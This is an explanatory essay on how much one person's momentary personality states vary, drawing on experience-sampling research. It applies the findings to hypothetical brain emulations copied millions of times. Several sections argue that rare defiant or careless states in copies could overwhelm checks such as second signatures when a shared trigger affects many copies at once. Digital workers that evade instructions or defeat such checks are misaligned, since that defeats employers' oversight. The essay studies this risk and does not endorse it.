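# Within-person variability of behavior and the rare states of a mind copied millions of times

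## Momentary states, traits and copied minds

Within-person variability is the spread of one person's behavior and feelings around that person's own average. Personality psychologists measure it by asking people several times a day what they are doing and how they feel. They find a good deal of it, and the same person can be careful at ten in the morning and careless at three. This variability matters for brain emulation, a hypothetical technology in which software would model a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Software is easy to copy, so anyone with one emulated worker could make a million. Suppose the original worker neglected the job for only one hour a year. If each copy had its bad hour at a different time, several hundred of the million would be neglecting the job at any moment of the working day. Whether this would happen depends on how people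 vary and how someone would run the copies.

### Traits and states

A trait is a person's typical way of acting, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire or by averaging many moments. A state is how the person is acting or feeling at one moment, on the same dimension as the trait. A usually quiet man who talks about his allotment for ten minutes without pause is in an extraverted state, even though he is introverted by trait.

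Researchers observe states through experience sampling. William Fleeson describes the usual procedure in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). Participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits describes what they are doing at that moment. The traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (which many researchers call openness). Fleeson calls them the best candidates for broad traits, "if any such traits in fact exist." A person's ratings for each trait form a density distribution, which shows how often the person showed each level of the state. The rare, extreme end of the distribution is its tail.

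Of the five traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness matter most for copied workers. Conscientiousness covers care, order and persistence, while agreeableness covers cooperation and consideration for other people. An undiligent state, a moment in which a person works carelessly or neglects the task, is at the low end of conscientiousness. A defiant state is a moment in which a person is disposed to refuse, evade or work against an instruction. Some defiance surely reflects low agreeableness, but the two don't match closely. A clerk who refuses to backdate a contract may be polite about it, and is arguably being conscientious.

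Ruth, an invented bookkeeper, rates her own conscientiousness at the end of each hour of an eight-hour day. She writes down 6, 5, 6, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 5. Her average is 5, and if it stays there over many days, 5 is her trait. Her within-person variability is the standard deviation of her ratings, which expresses how far a typical rating lies from the average. The calculation subtracts 5 from each rating, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Ruth's squared differences add up to 8 over eight hours, so their average is 1 and the standard deviation is also 1.

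Between-person variability is measured across people, so suppose the office has five bookkeepers whose long-run averages are 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The same calculation on those five numbers gives a standard deviation of about 0.7. Ruth therefore varies more over one day than the bookkeepers' averages vary from one another. The numbers are made up, but Fleeson reports the same ordering from several studies of real people. Ruth's eight ratings cannot show the tail of her distribution. An hour that deserves a 1 may come once a season or never, and a day's ratings look the same either way.

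### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued for years over whether traits describe anything. The argument began in earnest in 1968, when Walter Mischel reviewed studies that had compared the same people's behavior in different situations, including Hartshorne and May's 1928 work on moral character. According to Fleeson, Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. A correlation of 1 would mean that people keep the same relative positions from one situation to the next, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their position in one does not help predict their position in the other. At .3 or .4, the most talkative guest at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that the situation drives behavior and that traits do not exist. Others, the interactionists, agreed that situations are powerful but argued that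 personality shows in how each individual reacts to them. A stable reaction of this kind is an if-then pattern. For example, if a supervisor corrects Ruth in public, then she goes silent and does the minimum until lunch.

Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that people may vary a great deal and still differ in the average around which they vary. Fleeson tested this by splitting each participant's ratings into separate weeks, averaging each week and correlating the averages. The correlations were typically around .9, which he ranks among the highest in psychology. In 2004 he concluded that both sides had been right. Traits predict only weakly what someone is doing at a given moment, but they predict very well how that person acts on average over weeks.

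Ruth's office shows why these findings do not conflict. The variance is the standard deviation squared, so it is 1 within each bookkeeper (assume they all fluctuate as much as Ruth) and 0.5 between them. Assume also that each hour's rating is independent of the last. Then the expected correlation between two single hours is the between-person share of the total variance:

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33

Averaging over *n* hours leaves the differences between people intact and shrinks the within-person part to 1/*n*. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

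0.5 / (0.5 + 1/*n*)

which reaches 0.9 at *n* = 18, a little over two days' worth of ratings. So people whose averages never move at all can produce a figure like Mischel's or a figure like Fleeson's, depending on whether one correlates hours or weeks. This is only a sketch, since Mischel's studies compared different situations and not random hours. Still, it brings out what a good trait score is worth to an employer. It promises a good average, and leaves plenty of room for a bad hour.

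### What an emulation would be

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

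By that standard, not every "digital twin" is an emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford's Digital Brain Project plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Zanichelli and colleagues consider non-invasive imaging too coarse for emulation because it cannot resolve individual neurons. In the method they describe, researchers would record a living brain's activity, preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, image the slices, trace the wiring and fit a working model to all of these data.

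The distinction matters for rare states because Ruth's worst hours may not appear in her diary. A model trained on the diary could therefore lack them, or could have strange failures that were never hers. An emulation should reproduce her worst hours along with everything else, but it would have to be accurate about her rare states as well as her average behavior, and nobody has a test for that. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation even in small animals, and that present models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signaling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits respond. Because these chemicals affect alertness and mood, a model without them might well reproduce Ruth's skills but not her bad afternoons.

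Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. As of September 2026, the largest complete brain map covered a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which have just over 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) wrote in *A connectomics milestone* that modeling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach." The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away."

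### Copies, templates and saved states

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest picture of a world with emulated workers. Hanson assumes that emulations ("ems") have become cheap and uses standard economics and social science to work out what follows. Copying an em requires only spare hardware. The copy starts with the same memories and mental habits as the original, and their experiences then diverge. Training is very cheap because an employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. They would start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks would last about an hour of subjective time.

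The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines a reason to want copies besides cheap labor, the hope that emulations could "scale trusted human cognition" during the development of very capable AI. On that plan, the copies are valuable only because they are trustworthy, so a rare defiant hour would matter much more than it does in bookkeeping.

The template is the emulated mind that someone chooses to copy. A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation at one moment, and it can be used to start any number of copies. "State" has a broader meaning here than in psychology, because the snapshot includes Ruth's memories and skills as well as her mood at the time. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. An employer could therefore choose among many saved states of Ruth, including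 one from nine o'clock on a good Tuesday, and start every copy from that one.

Copying also changes where the variability in a workforce comes from. In the office of five bookkeepers, the total variance in conscientiousness is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from differences between people and 1 from each person's own fluctuations. Replacing all five with copies of Ruth would remove the 0.5 but leave the 1, if the copies fluctuate as she does. A more conscientious template would raise the average, but two-thirds of the original variance would remain unless that person were also unusually steady. Such people may be worth looking for, since Fleeson found that individuals differ reliably in how variable they are.

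### The argument

The worry about copied minds can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. A person's momentary states range widely.
2. The range includes, rarely, undiligent or defiant states that lead to acts.
3. Copies of the person would spread over that range as the person's own hours do.
4. Whoever runs the copies does not remove those states beforehand.

Therefore, with enough copies, some are in such states at any time.

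The number of copies needed depends on how rare the states are. Suppose Ruth works 2,000 hours a year, and in one of them she sees a wrong figure and lets it stand because she can't be bothered. The chance that any given hour is that one is 1 in 2,000. If her copies are spread out as in premise 3, 2,000 of them would include an average of one in that state at any time, and a million would include 500.

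The wide range of states is the premise with the most research behind it, but a wide range doesn't show that a person has rare, extreme states. Someone whose ratings run from 2 to 6 on a seven-point scale varies a lot, and may still never do anything that an employer would mind. Experience sampling is also unlikely to catch such states. Five ratings a day for two weeks makes 70 ratings, and 70 randomly chosen working hours have about a 3 or 4 percent chance of including Ruth's one bad hour in 2,000. Even a bad state may not lead to a bad act, since many people spend an hour resenting their employer and still send out the invoices.

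The move from one person's hours to many copies is probably the most contestable step. Ruth's bad hours have causes, such as a short night, a public correction or the fourth hour of a dull reconciliation, and copies that never encounter those causes would not have those hours. Copying also does not create any spread by itself. Unless the software contains some randomness, two copies that start from the same saved state and receive exactly the same inputs will do exactly the same thing, so the spread has to come from differences in what happens to them. Many copies may also react at once to a shared trigger, which is an input or situation that moves many copies of the same mind into the same state together. For example, a badly worded instruction might go to all million Ruths at nine o'clock and strike every one of them as an insult.

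So premise 3 can fail in a reassuring way, with fewer bad copies than the argument predicts, or in an alarming way, with none for months and then all of them at once. Employers already know how to handle the steady trickle that the argument predicts. Any organization with a million human staff has careless people on duty at every hour, and it manages with audits and second signatures. Those safeguards work because the person who checks is usually not having a bad hour at the same time as the person who made the mistake. A second signature is much less useful if both people are copies of Ruth and the same instruction has just annoyed them both.

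Employers would have every reason to make premise 4 false by choosing steady templates, testing them and starting copies only from good moments. Hanson expects competition to favor conscientious and agreeable ems, and expects low variance in productivity to be desirable in em workers. Premise 4 would still hold if employers missed only some of the rare states, and a state that occurs once in 2,000 hours is easy to miss in a week of watching a template.

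## How much one person varies, and how much of the measured variation is real

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that a person's momentary states range widely, consists of people's ratings of themselves. These ratings vary a lot, but it is harder to tell how much of the variation reflects real changes in the person and how much comes from the way people fill out the form.

### The size of the spread

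The main findings come from three experience-sampling studies in Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), in which participants rated their behavior over two to three weeks of ordinary life. Fleeson found that the typical participant "regularly and routinely manifested nearly all levels of all traits." For conscientiousness, this means that someone who usually works carefully will also report hours of middling or little effort in the same few weeks.

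The typical participant's within-person standard deviation was larger than the between-person standard deviation for all five traits. The axis of Fleeson's chart is marked from 0 to 1, so both were apparently about one point or less on a seven-point scale. Fleeson also found that behavior varied as much within a person as mood did, and people think of moods as temporary rather than as traits.

The claim that people "vary as much as they differ" compares the spread of one person's moments with the spread of different people's averages, not with the spread of everybody's moments. In the invented office, Ruth's hours have a standard deviation of 1, and the five bookkeepers' averages have one of about 0.7. If all five bookkeepers' hours were pooled, the standard deviation would be the square root of 1.5, or about 1.2. Ruth therefore varies more than the averages do and less than the office as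 a whole. The claim also doesn't mean that the five bookkeepers are interchangeable. The one who averages 4 spends an ordinary day at a level that Ruth reaches only in her poorer hours.

The comparison also depends on who is in the sample. Five accountants of the same age at the same firm probably have more similar averages than five strangers do. Ruth's spread would look larger beside the differences among the accountants, even if her behavior varied no more than before. Many experience-sampling studies recruit university students, which may well inflate the ratio of within-person to between-person variation. The comparison with mood does not have this problem because both measures are of variation within the same person.

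### Predicting a moment and predicting an average

In 2009 Fleeson and Gallagher combined 15 experience-sampling studies, run over eight years, with more than 20,000 reports of behavior. Participants also filled in an ordinary personality questionnaire. Breil, Geukes and colleagues (2019), in *Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion*, cite the extraversion results: the questionnaire score correlated .18 with extraverted behavior in a single report and .42 with a person's average across reports. Across the five traits, Fleeson and Gallagher's correlations with average behavior ranged from .42 to .56. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives a slightly higher benchmark of .21 for extraversion in a single report.

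Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. A questionnaire score therefore accounts for 3 or 4 percent of the variance in how extraverted people act at single moments, and for 18 to 31 percent of the variance in their averages. Watching Ruth for a week would be a better way to learn how she works on average than giving her a questionnaire, because averages from different weeks correlate at about .9. One week's average thus accounts for about 81 percent of the variance in another's.

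The gap between .18 and .42 also allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance lies within people. A single state is the person's average plus that moment's departure from it. The questionnaire helps to predict the average, but it gives no clue as to whether Ruth will be above or below her average at three o'clock. The correlation with a single state is therefore smaller, by a factor that depends on how much of the variance lies between people:

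correlation with one state = correlation with the average × √*b*

Here *b* is the between-person share of the total variance. With .18 and .42, *b* = (.18/.42)², or about .18, and with .21 in place of .18, it is .25. On these figures, at least three-quarters of the variance in extraverted behavior lies within people, and one person's spread is roughly twice the spread of people's averages. The calculation is crude, because it treats each person's average as exact and mixes figures from different sets of studies. But it fits the 2009 meta-analysis, which, according to *How Stable, Really?*, found more variation within people than between them. *How Stable, Really?* also reports that variability was particularly high for extraversion and for conscientiousness, which is the trait an employer of copies would care about most.

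The within-person share is much lower in more recent data. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) reports direct estimates of *b*, which psychologists call intraclass correlations, in daily life. They run from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness, with the other three traits in between, so 42 to 52 percent of the variance is within people. For extraversion, one person's spread is therefore about equal to the spread of different people's averages, and for agreeableness it is a little smaller.

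The within-person share does not seem to be a fixed fact about people, since two estimates for the same trait differ this much. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* (Podsakoff et al., 2019) analyzed 1,051,808 observations from 222 studies that followed people over time, and found that the share depended on what the researchers measured and how. So there is no single figure for how much "behavior at work" varies within a person. An employer who wanted to know how much Ruth's checking of invoices varies would have to measure that, rather than rely on a study of how talkative she is.

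The first premise does not depend on the higher figure. If 42 percent of the variance lies within people, a worker's behavior still varies a lot from hour to hour. The premise would be in more doubt if much of that 42 percent were not variation in behavior.

### Random error

Some of the spread is certainly noise. Suppose Ruth works with the same care at ten o'clock and at eleven, but writes down 5 the first time and 6 the second because she took the question a little differently. The difference adds to her standard deviation even though her behavior didn't change. Noise of this kind mostly cancels out when many ratings are averaged over a week, so high correlations between weeks are not evidence that the hourly ratings are mostly free of it.

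Researchers can estimate the noise by asking several related questions at the same moment. When a person's answers about feeling sad, angry and anxious rise and fall together, the changes are probably real, but if the answers change independently, much of the movement is probably noise. Anvari, Rensing and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, followed 399 people in the United Kingdom for seven days, with up to five surveys a day. They estimated the reliability of within-person changes at .74 for negative mood and .84 for positive mood, which means about 26 percent and 16 percent of the within-person variance was noise. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, removing the noise would shrink a person's measured spread by only about 14 percent and 8 percent. Noise would have to make up three-quarters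 of the variance for its removal to halve the spread.

These figures are for mood scores, each based on six questions. The same participants answered only ten questions about personality, covering all five traits, and shorter scales are generally noisier. The method also misses any error that affects all of the answers at once, such as when someone taps down the screen without reading. Anvari and colleagues threw out answers that took less than 650 milliseconds, but this removed only 422 answers and seven whole surveys, and many inattentive people take longer than that to answer. The noise in other studies is also hard to look up. Brose et al. (2020), in *Measurement of within person affect variation*, reviewed the research on mood published in *Emotion* since 2005 and found no agreement on how to measure changes within a person. They add that researchers have methods for estimating the reliability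 of such changes but do not report it comprehensively.

The table applies the worse of the two mood figures to the personality estimates as a rough test of how much noise could matter. The ratio in the last two columns is one person's spread divided by the spread of people's averages.

| Trait and source | Between-person share | Within-person share | Ratio as measured | Ratio with 26% of within-person variance removed |
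|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, calculated from Fleeson and Gallagher's correlations | .18 | .82 | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Extraversion, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* | .48 | .52 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* | .58 | .42 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

After the correction, whether one person varies more than people differ from each other depends on the study. But even in the last row, one person's moments spread nearly three-quarters as widely as people's averages do, which is still a wide range. Noise matters more at the extremes, where a slip of the thumb can produce a rating of 1 even if the person hadn't been careless that hour.

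### Habits of rating

When asked to rate how cheerful they are from 1 to 7, some people pick 1 or 7, while others who feel much the same stay between 3 and 5. Psychologists call these habits response styles. They are harder to deal with than random error because they don't cancel out over time. A person who uses the whole scale will look changeable week after week.

Baird, Lucas and Donnellan (2017), in *The Role of Response Styles in the Assessment of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, looked for response styles in ratings that had nothing to do with the raters' own personalities. In two studies, of 149 and 202 people, participants rated their own personality repeatedly. They also rated their satisfaction with 25 neutral things, such as their telephone number, and the characteristics of four characters from *The Simpsons*. People whose self-ratings varied more also tended to give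 more varied ratings to the neutral things and the cartoon characters. It is hard to see why real variation in someone's personality would affect how widely they rate cartoon characters, so response styles are the likely explanation.

Another possible explanation is that changeable people also see sharper differences in the world around them. To check this, Baird and colleagues had participants in the second study rate the weather every day for two weeks. They all lived in the same city and had the same weather, so any difference in how widely their ratings varied should have come from their rating habits. Variability in the weather ratings had only small correlations with variability in mood and personality, between .08 and .22. It hardly rained during those two weeks, though, so there was little for the question about rain to measure.

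Anvari and colleagues tried again with pictures, which participants rated for how blurry, dark or colorful they were, both at the start and on each day of the study. The researchers correlated the spread in these ratings with the spread in ratings of mood, personality and self-esteem. One of the ten correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was .13, for a questionnaire in which people described themselves among friends, family and strangers or with a partner. The correlations that matter here, for personality ratings over the week, were .04 and −.05.

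This is encouraging, but pictures may be a weak test of rating habits. If people had a strong general tendency to use the ends of scales, those who spread their ratings widely for blurriness should have done so for color and darkness too. But the correlations between the three kinds of picture ranged only from .09 to .32, so either the habit is weak or the pictures did not capture it well. Nestler, Geukes and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Response Styles in the Study of Intraindividual Variability*, used two other experience-sampling studies and reached a conclusion closer to Baird's. They measured response styles reliably and found them moderately related to variability in personality, mood and self-esteem. Most of their results stayed the same when they controlled for response styles, because the styles were unrelated to the outcomes they were trying to predict. That is reassuring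 for research linking variability to well-being, but less helpful for working out how wide the spread really is.

The best estimate of the size of the distortion is for mood. Henninger, Menegola and colleagues (2025), in *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, reanalyzed ten sets of experience-sampling data from 1,254 people. They estimated each person's extreme responding, the tendency to choose the ends of a scale, from separate questionnaires, mostly about traits such as conscientiousness, so that the measure did not come from the mood ratings. Each additional unit of extreme responding went with a spread of mood about 13 percent larger. The estimated scores ran from about −0.7 to 1.0, so going from the lowest to the highest would widen a person's measured spread by about 23 percent.

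Individual people's spreads differed much more. With all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, most people had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2, but some were around 0.05 and others above 0.3. A 23 percent difference can account for only a little of this sixfold range, and Henninger and colleagues note that much of the difference between people remained unexplained. They studied only mood, but they think the same bias probably extends to other things people rate daily, including behavior.

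A preference for extreme answers can exaggerate variation but can't create it. It can turn a change from 4 to 5 into a change from 3 to 7, but a person who feels the same all day and always picks 7 has a standard deviation of zero. People who exaggerate may also be offset by others who stay near the middle of the scale and seem steadier than they are. Response styles therefore cast more doubt on the claim that Ruth is more changeable than her colleague than on the claim that both of them vary.

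### Variation that the ratings hide

The doubts so far all suggest that the measured spread is too large. Rating scales also hide variation, most obviously at their ends. Anvari and colleagues give the example of a person who averages 2 for negative mood on a scale from 1 to 7. That person can go only one point lower, so the ratings cannot spread as far as those of someone who averages 4. The limit has an exact form. For a person whose average is *m*, the largest possible standard deviation on a seven-point scale is

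√((*m* − 1)(7 − *m*))

The largest possible standard deviation on a 1-to-7 scale is 3 for someone who averages 4, about 2.2 for an average of 6, and about 1.7 for an average of 6.5. Nobody gets near these limits in practice, since a person would have to use only 1s and 7s. But an average near the end of the scale restricts measured variation well before the limit is reached. This affects the people who interest an employer most, because very conscientious workers have averages close to the top.

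This may partly explain why, as *How Stable, Really?* reports, people with higher levels of a trait in the 2009 meta-analysis tended to vary less in it. Highly conscientious people may really be steadier, or their ratings may have been too near the top of the scale to go much higher. When Anvari and colleagues statistically removed the influence of each person's average, it made almost no difference to who counted as variable in personality over the week, and the adjusted and unadjusted measures correlated .99. It made more difference for negative mood, where the correlation was .77 and most people's ratings were crowded near the bottom of the scale.

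For copied workers, it matters whether scores bunch at the top or the bottom of the scale. A conscientious person's good hours get similar scores near the top, which leaves room below for the bad ones. If Ruth averaged 6.5, she could still have an hour that deserved a 1. But everything from idling through an hour to walking out of the building would get the same 1.

Ratings also smooth over short lapses. Fleeson and Gallagher asked about behavior over the past half hour or so. If Ruth checks invoices carefully for twenty-five minutes and waves the rest through in five, she may honestly give herself a 5. Some moments are never rated at all. Participants in Anvari's study completed an average of 29 out of 35 possible surveys. Someone who can't be bothered with work at three o'clock may not be bothered to answer a survey then either, so behavior in the missing moments could easily be worse than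 in the rest.

### What other people see

People may also misjudge themselves in the moment. A manager who is being curt may think she is being efficient, and a tired clerk may feel he is trying very hard while achieving little. Adding more questions will not fix this, because the same person answers all of them, so someone else has to do the rating.

Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, ran the most thorough test of this kind. They brought 97 people into the laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, and 183 observers rated their behavior. The observers' ratings showed the same two patterns as self-ratings. Each person's behavior varied considerably between sessions, while the differences between people's averages remained stable. Using observers addresses the problem of response styles better than statistical corrections do. If Ruth tends to pick the ends of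 the scale, her habit cannot affect ratings that other people make. Observers also have rating habits and make random errors, but with 183 of them, no one person's habits could have produced the result.

How much people's behavior varies in a laboratory depends partly on what researchers ask them to do. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology described a study in which participants took part in 22 activities, including playing bingo and Twister, telling embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics. After each activity, the participant and two observers rated the participant's behavior using the same words. People would seem more extraverted playing Twister than discussing the withdrawal of life support. A day of bookkeeping has less variety, so someone observing Ruth at work would probably see a smaller spread in her behavior.

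In a German study by Breil and colleagues, 124 people reported on their real-life social interactions, and their interaction partners rated how sociable they had been. The partners' ratings changed with the situation, such as whether it was pleasant or demanding, and the effect depended on the participant's trait extraversion. So partners notice some of the variation too.

But sociability is easy to observe, since anyone across the room can tell whether a man is talking. When Ruth decides to let a wrong figure stand, she looks as if she is doing her job. People also tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, as participants in a laboratory study do. Fleeson and Law's observers saw at most 1,940 hours of behavior, slightly less than one of Ruth's working years, spread over 97 people. Their study is good evidence that the ordinary range of behavior is wide, but it was unlikely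 to catch the rare hour in which somebody stops caring.

### Steady people and changeable people

In Fleeson's 2001 studies, participants showed stable differences in how much they varied and in the skew and kurtosis of their ratings. Skew describes whether the unusual ratings fall mainly on one side of the average. Kurtosis describes roughly how much of the spread comes from rare, extreme ratings rather than frequent, moderate ones. Both matter for copied workers because the standard deviation alone can be misleading. A colleague of Ruth's who rates exactly 4 in half of his hours and exactly 6 in the other half would have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as hers, but he would never have a careless hour.

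Stability alone cannot show that a difference in variability between people is real, because response styles are stable too. Baird (2006), in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, pointed out that these styles may add variance that is "reliable, yet irrelevant." If one person always uses the whole scale and another never does, a researcher will find a stable difference in variability between them even if they behave in exactly the same way.

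Other evidence suggests that a good part of the measured variation is real. Anvari and colleagues found that people whose personality ratings varied more over the week also had more variable moods, with correlations of .55 for negative mood and .67 for positive mood. A rating habit could produce this pattern, but it should then also have appeared when people rated the pictures, and it mostly did not. In Henninger's reanalysis, too, a preference for extreme ratings accounted for only a small part of the differences in how much people's moods varied. Nestler's moderate correlations and the weakness of the pictures as a test are reasons for caution. On balance, it is reasonable to believe that some people really are steadier than others, but not to trust anyone's exact place in the ranking.

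An interviewer who asks Ruth what she is usually like may get a useful answer, but will learn little by asking how much she fluctuates. In the seven-day study, participants' own views of how changeable they were correlated only .15 to .22 with how much their personality ratings varied. They were much better at recalling their averages. At the end of the week, their memory of how they had felt correlated .85 with the average of their ratings for negative mood and .91 for positive mood.

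It also takes longer to measure a person's steadiness than their average. Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, used two studies that followed people's moods in bursts separated by long gaps. To get a correlation of .50 between one year and the next, they needed about 14 reports per person for average mood and about 42 for the spread of mood. At five reports a day, that is about three days for the average and more than eight for the spread. Even with a correlation of .50, if an employer measured a large group of candidates this way and picked someone two standard deviations steadier than the group's average, the best guess for the following year would be only one standard deviation steadier.

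## Why the same person acts differently from hour to hour

The causes of Ruth's changes in behavior matter as much as the size of the changes, because a copy would inherit only some of those causes. A copy made on an evening when Ruth is tired starts out tired, but it may never meet the supervisor whose remarks upset her.

### The two sides of a trait

Trait researchers traditionally treated a person's departures from their own average as error and averaged them away. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Shoda compare this to studying climate while ignoring weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it does not explain why it rains on a particular day.

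*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) divides a trait into a descriptive side and an explanatory side. The descriptive side is the density distribution of the person's states. The explanatory side is the set of processes that produce those states, such as how the person interprets a situation, what they want from it and how they react. "Ruth is conscientious" can therefore mean that she usually works carefully, or it can refer to whatever in her makes her do so.

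Copying Ruth would copy only the explanatory side of her traits, the mechanisms that produce her states. Their distribution also depends on her supervisor, her neighbors' dog and the end of the financial year. A perfect copy that spent its time on error-free invoices in a quiet room could have a much narrower spread of states than she does.

The theory is partly a plan for future work, since one of its main points is that researchers should identify the mechanisms. Mischel and Shoda's candidates are differences in how people interpret events, what they expect, feel, and want, and which skills and plans they have for getting what they want. These processes trigger one another, so a small event can have a long chain of effects.

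### One careless afternoon

Suppose Ruth has slept badly. At two o'clock her supervisor tells her, in front of a trainee, that she has charged an invoice to the wrong account. She takes this as a comment on her competence rather than as information about the invoice. She has also come to expect that nobody notices the invoices she gets right, so she doubts that taking more care would win back any credit. She is annoyed, and after a bad night the annoyance is hard to shake off. By half past two she just wants to get through the afternoon and is no longer trying to get the ledger right. She starts to skip her usual check of each invoice against the order for suppliers she trusts.

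At three Ruth reaches an invoice for 5,940 against an order for 5,490. The difference, 450, is divisible by nine, which bookkeepers learn to treat as a sign of two swapped digits. Ruth notices this but enters 5,940 anyway. She gives herself a 2 for the hour. At four a colleague asks for her help with a tax question and thanks her warmly. Ruth then goes back and queries the invoice. She rates the last hour a 5.

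It would be hard to say which cause produced the 2. Mischel and Shoda cite research in which people already in a bad mood became far more demoralized by negative feedback than it warranted. After a good night, Ruth might have lost ten minutes to the same remark. People also partly create their own situations. If Ruth had done the dull invoices in the morning instead of putting them off, she would have been doing something she liked better when the remark came.

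### If-then patterns

If Ruth reacts this way whenever someone corrects her in public, she has an if-then pattern. Some of the best evidence for such patterns comes from a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright. According to Mischel and Shoda, observers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, adds that the children had emotional disturbances, so their reactions may have been stronger than those of most children or of adults like Ruth.

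Earlier studies had usually defined situations as places or activities, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The camp researchers wanted to know what mattered to the children in those places. They asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, then collected the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." The most prominent features were whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers settled on five situations: being teased or threatened by another child, being approached in a friendly way by another child, being praised by an adult, being warned by an adult, and being given a time-out from the group's activity by an adult.

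The researchers scored each child's behavior against the group's norm for that situation. Most children are presumably more aggressive when teased than when praised, so we learn nothing about a particular child from that difference. One child's verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above the group's average when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, in response to friendly approaches. According to Macmillan, the two were similar in overall verbal aggression, so comparing only their averages would have missed the difference.

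The researchers tested whether these profiles were due to chance by splitting each child's encounters into two samples and correlating the two resulting profiles. If the profiles had been random, the correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. When two samples are equally noisy, the correlation between them estimates how much of the variance in each is stable. So nearly half of the variance in a child's profile was stable for verbal aggression, and about a fifth was stable for friendly talk. Each child's correlation rests on only five situations, so the averages are more reliable than any one child's figure.

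Compliance matters most for copied workers, since noncompliance is close to a defiant state. Its stability was .45 even when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations. A child might reliably obey after a warning and refuse after a time-out, although both are unpleasant encounters with an adult. One behavior appeared under an even narrower condition: only one child in the whole summer became physically aggressive after an adult's praise. An observer who watched that child only during warnings and teasing would have missed this.

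Mischel and Shoda also reanalyzed a study of adults, in which observers at Carleton College repeatedly recorded how conscientiously 63 students behaved in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But the pattern of where they were more and less conscientious had an average stability over time near .5, while the pattern of students who considered themselves inconsistent had hardly any. A job candidate who says "I'm very consistent" may therefore be right about her pattern over time, even if she is careful with the accounts and careless with the filing every week, but an employer wants to know whether she is careful with both.

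In 2007, Fleeson examined which features of situations predict which states. *Contra-Trait Effort and Trait Stability* (Gallagher, 2010) cites that work among the evidence that behavior which looks inconsistent can be a stable pattern. Every copy of Ruth would inherit her if-then patterns, which are her tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, but a copy would show a pattern only if it met the situation that triggers it.

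### How much the situation explains

The camp correlations measure how reliably children differ in their reactions, not how much of their behavior depends on the situation. Scoring each child relative to the group removed the effects that situations have on everyone. These effects can be large. For example, both careful and careless bookkeepers stop working when a fire alarm rings.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* distinguishes two ways a situation can matter. Contact is what a person objectively encounters, and construal is how the person interprets it. If Ruth's supervisor makes the same remark on Monday and Thursday, she may hear it as advice the first time and an insult the second. In one of the two studies, 189 people joined six weekly online group sessions with a standard format, which began with friendly topics and moved on to controversial ones. They filled in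 a short questionnaire about every 15 minutes. In the other study, 1,596 people reported on their daily lives, including whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing. Participants in both studies rated their own states and the situation, for example how much it involved duty or conflict.

In both studies, people's states changed along with their perceptions of the situation, and the links were small to medium. By the usual convention, that means correlations of about .1 to .3, so each perceived feature would account for about 1 to 9 percent of the within-person variance in a state. Features overlap, so their shares can't just be added together, but even two entirely separate medium links would explain only 18 percent. In daily life, some links also changed in strength or reversed depending on who people were with, where they were or what they were doing.

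The sessions held contact only roughly constant, because a group can have a pleasant discussion one week and a tedious one the next. Another problem is that the same person rated the situation and their own state. A bad mood can make Ruth work carelessly and see hostility in an ordinary email, which would link carelessness to perceived hostility even if the email had no effect on her work. In earlier research, several of these links did weaken or disappear once researchers took momentary mood into account.

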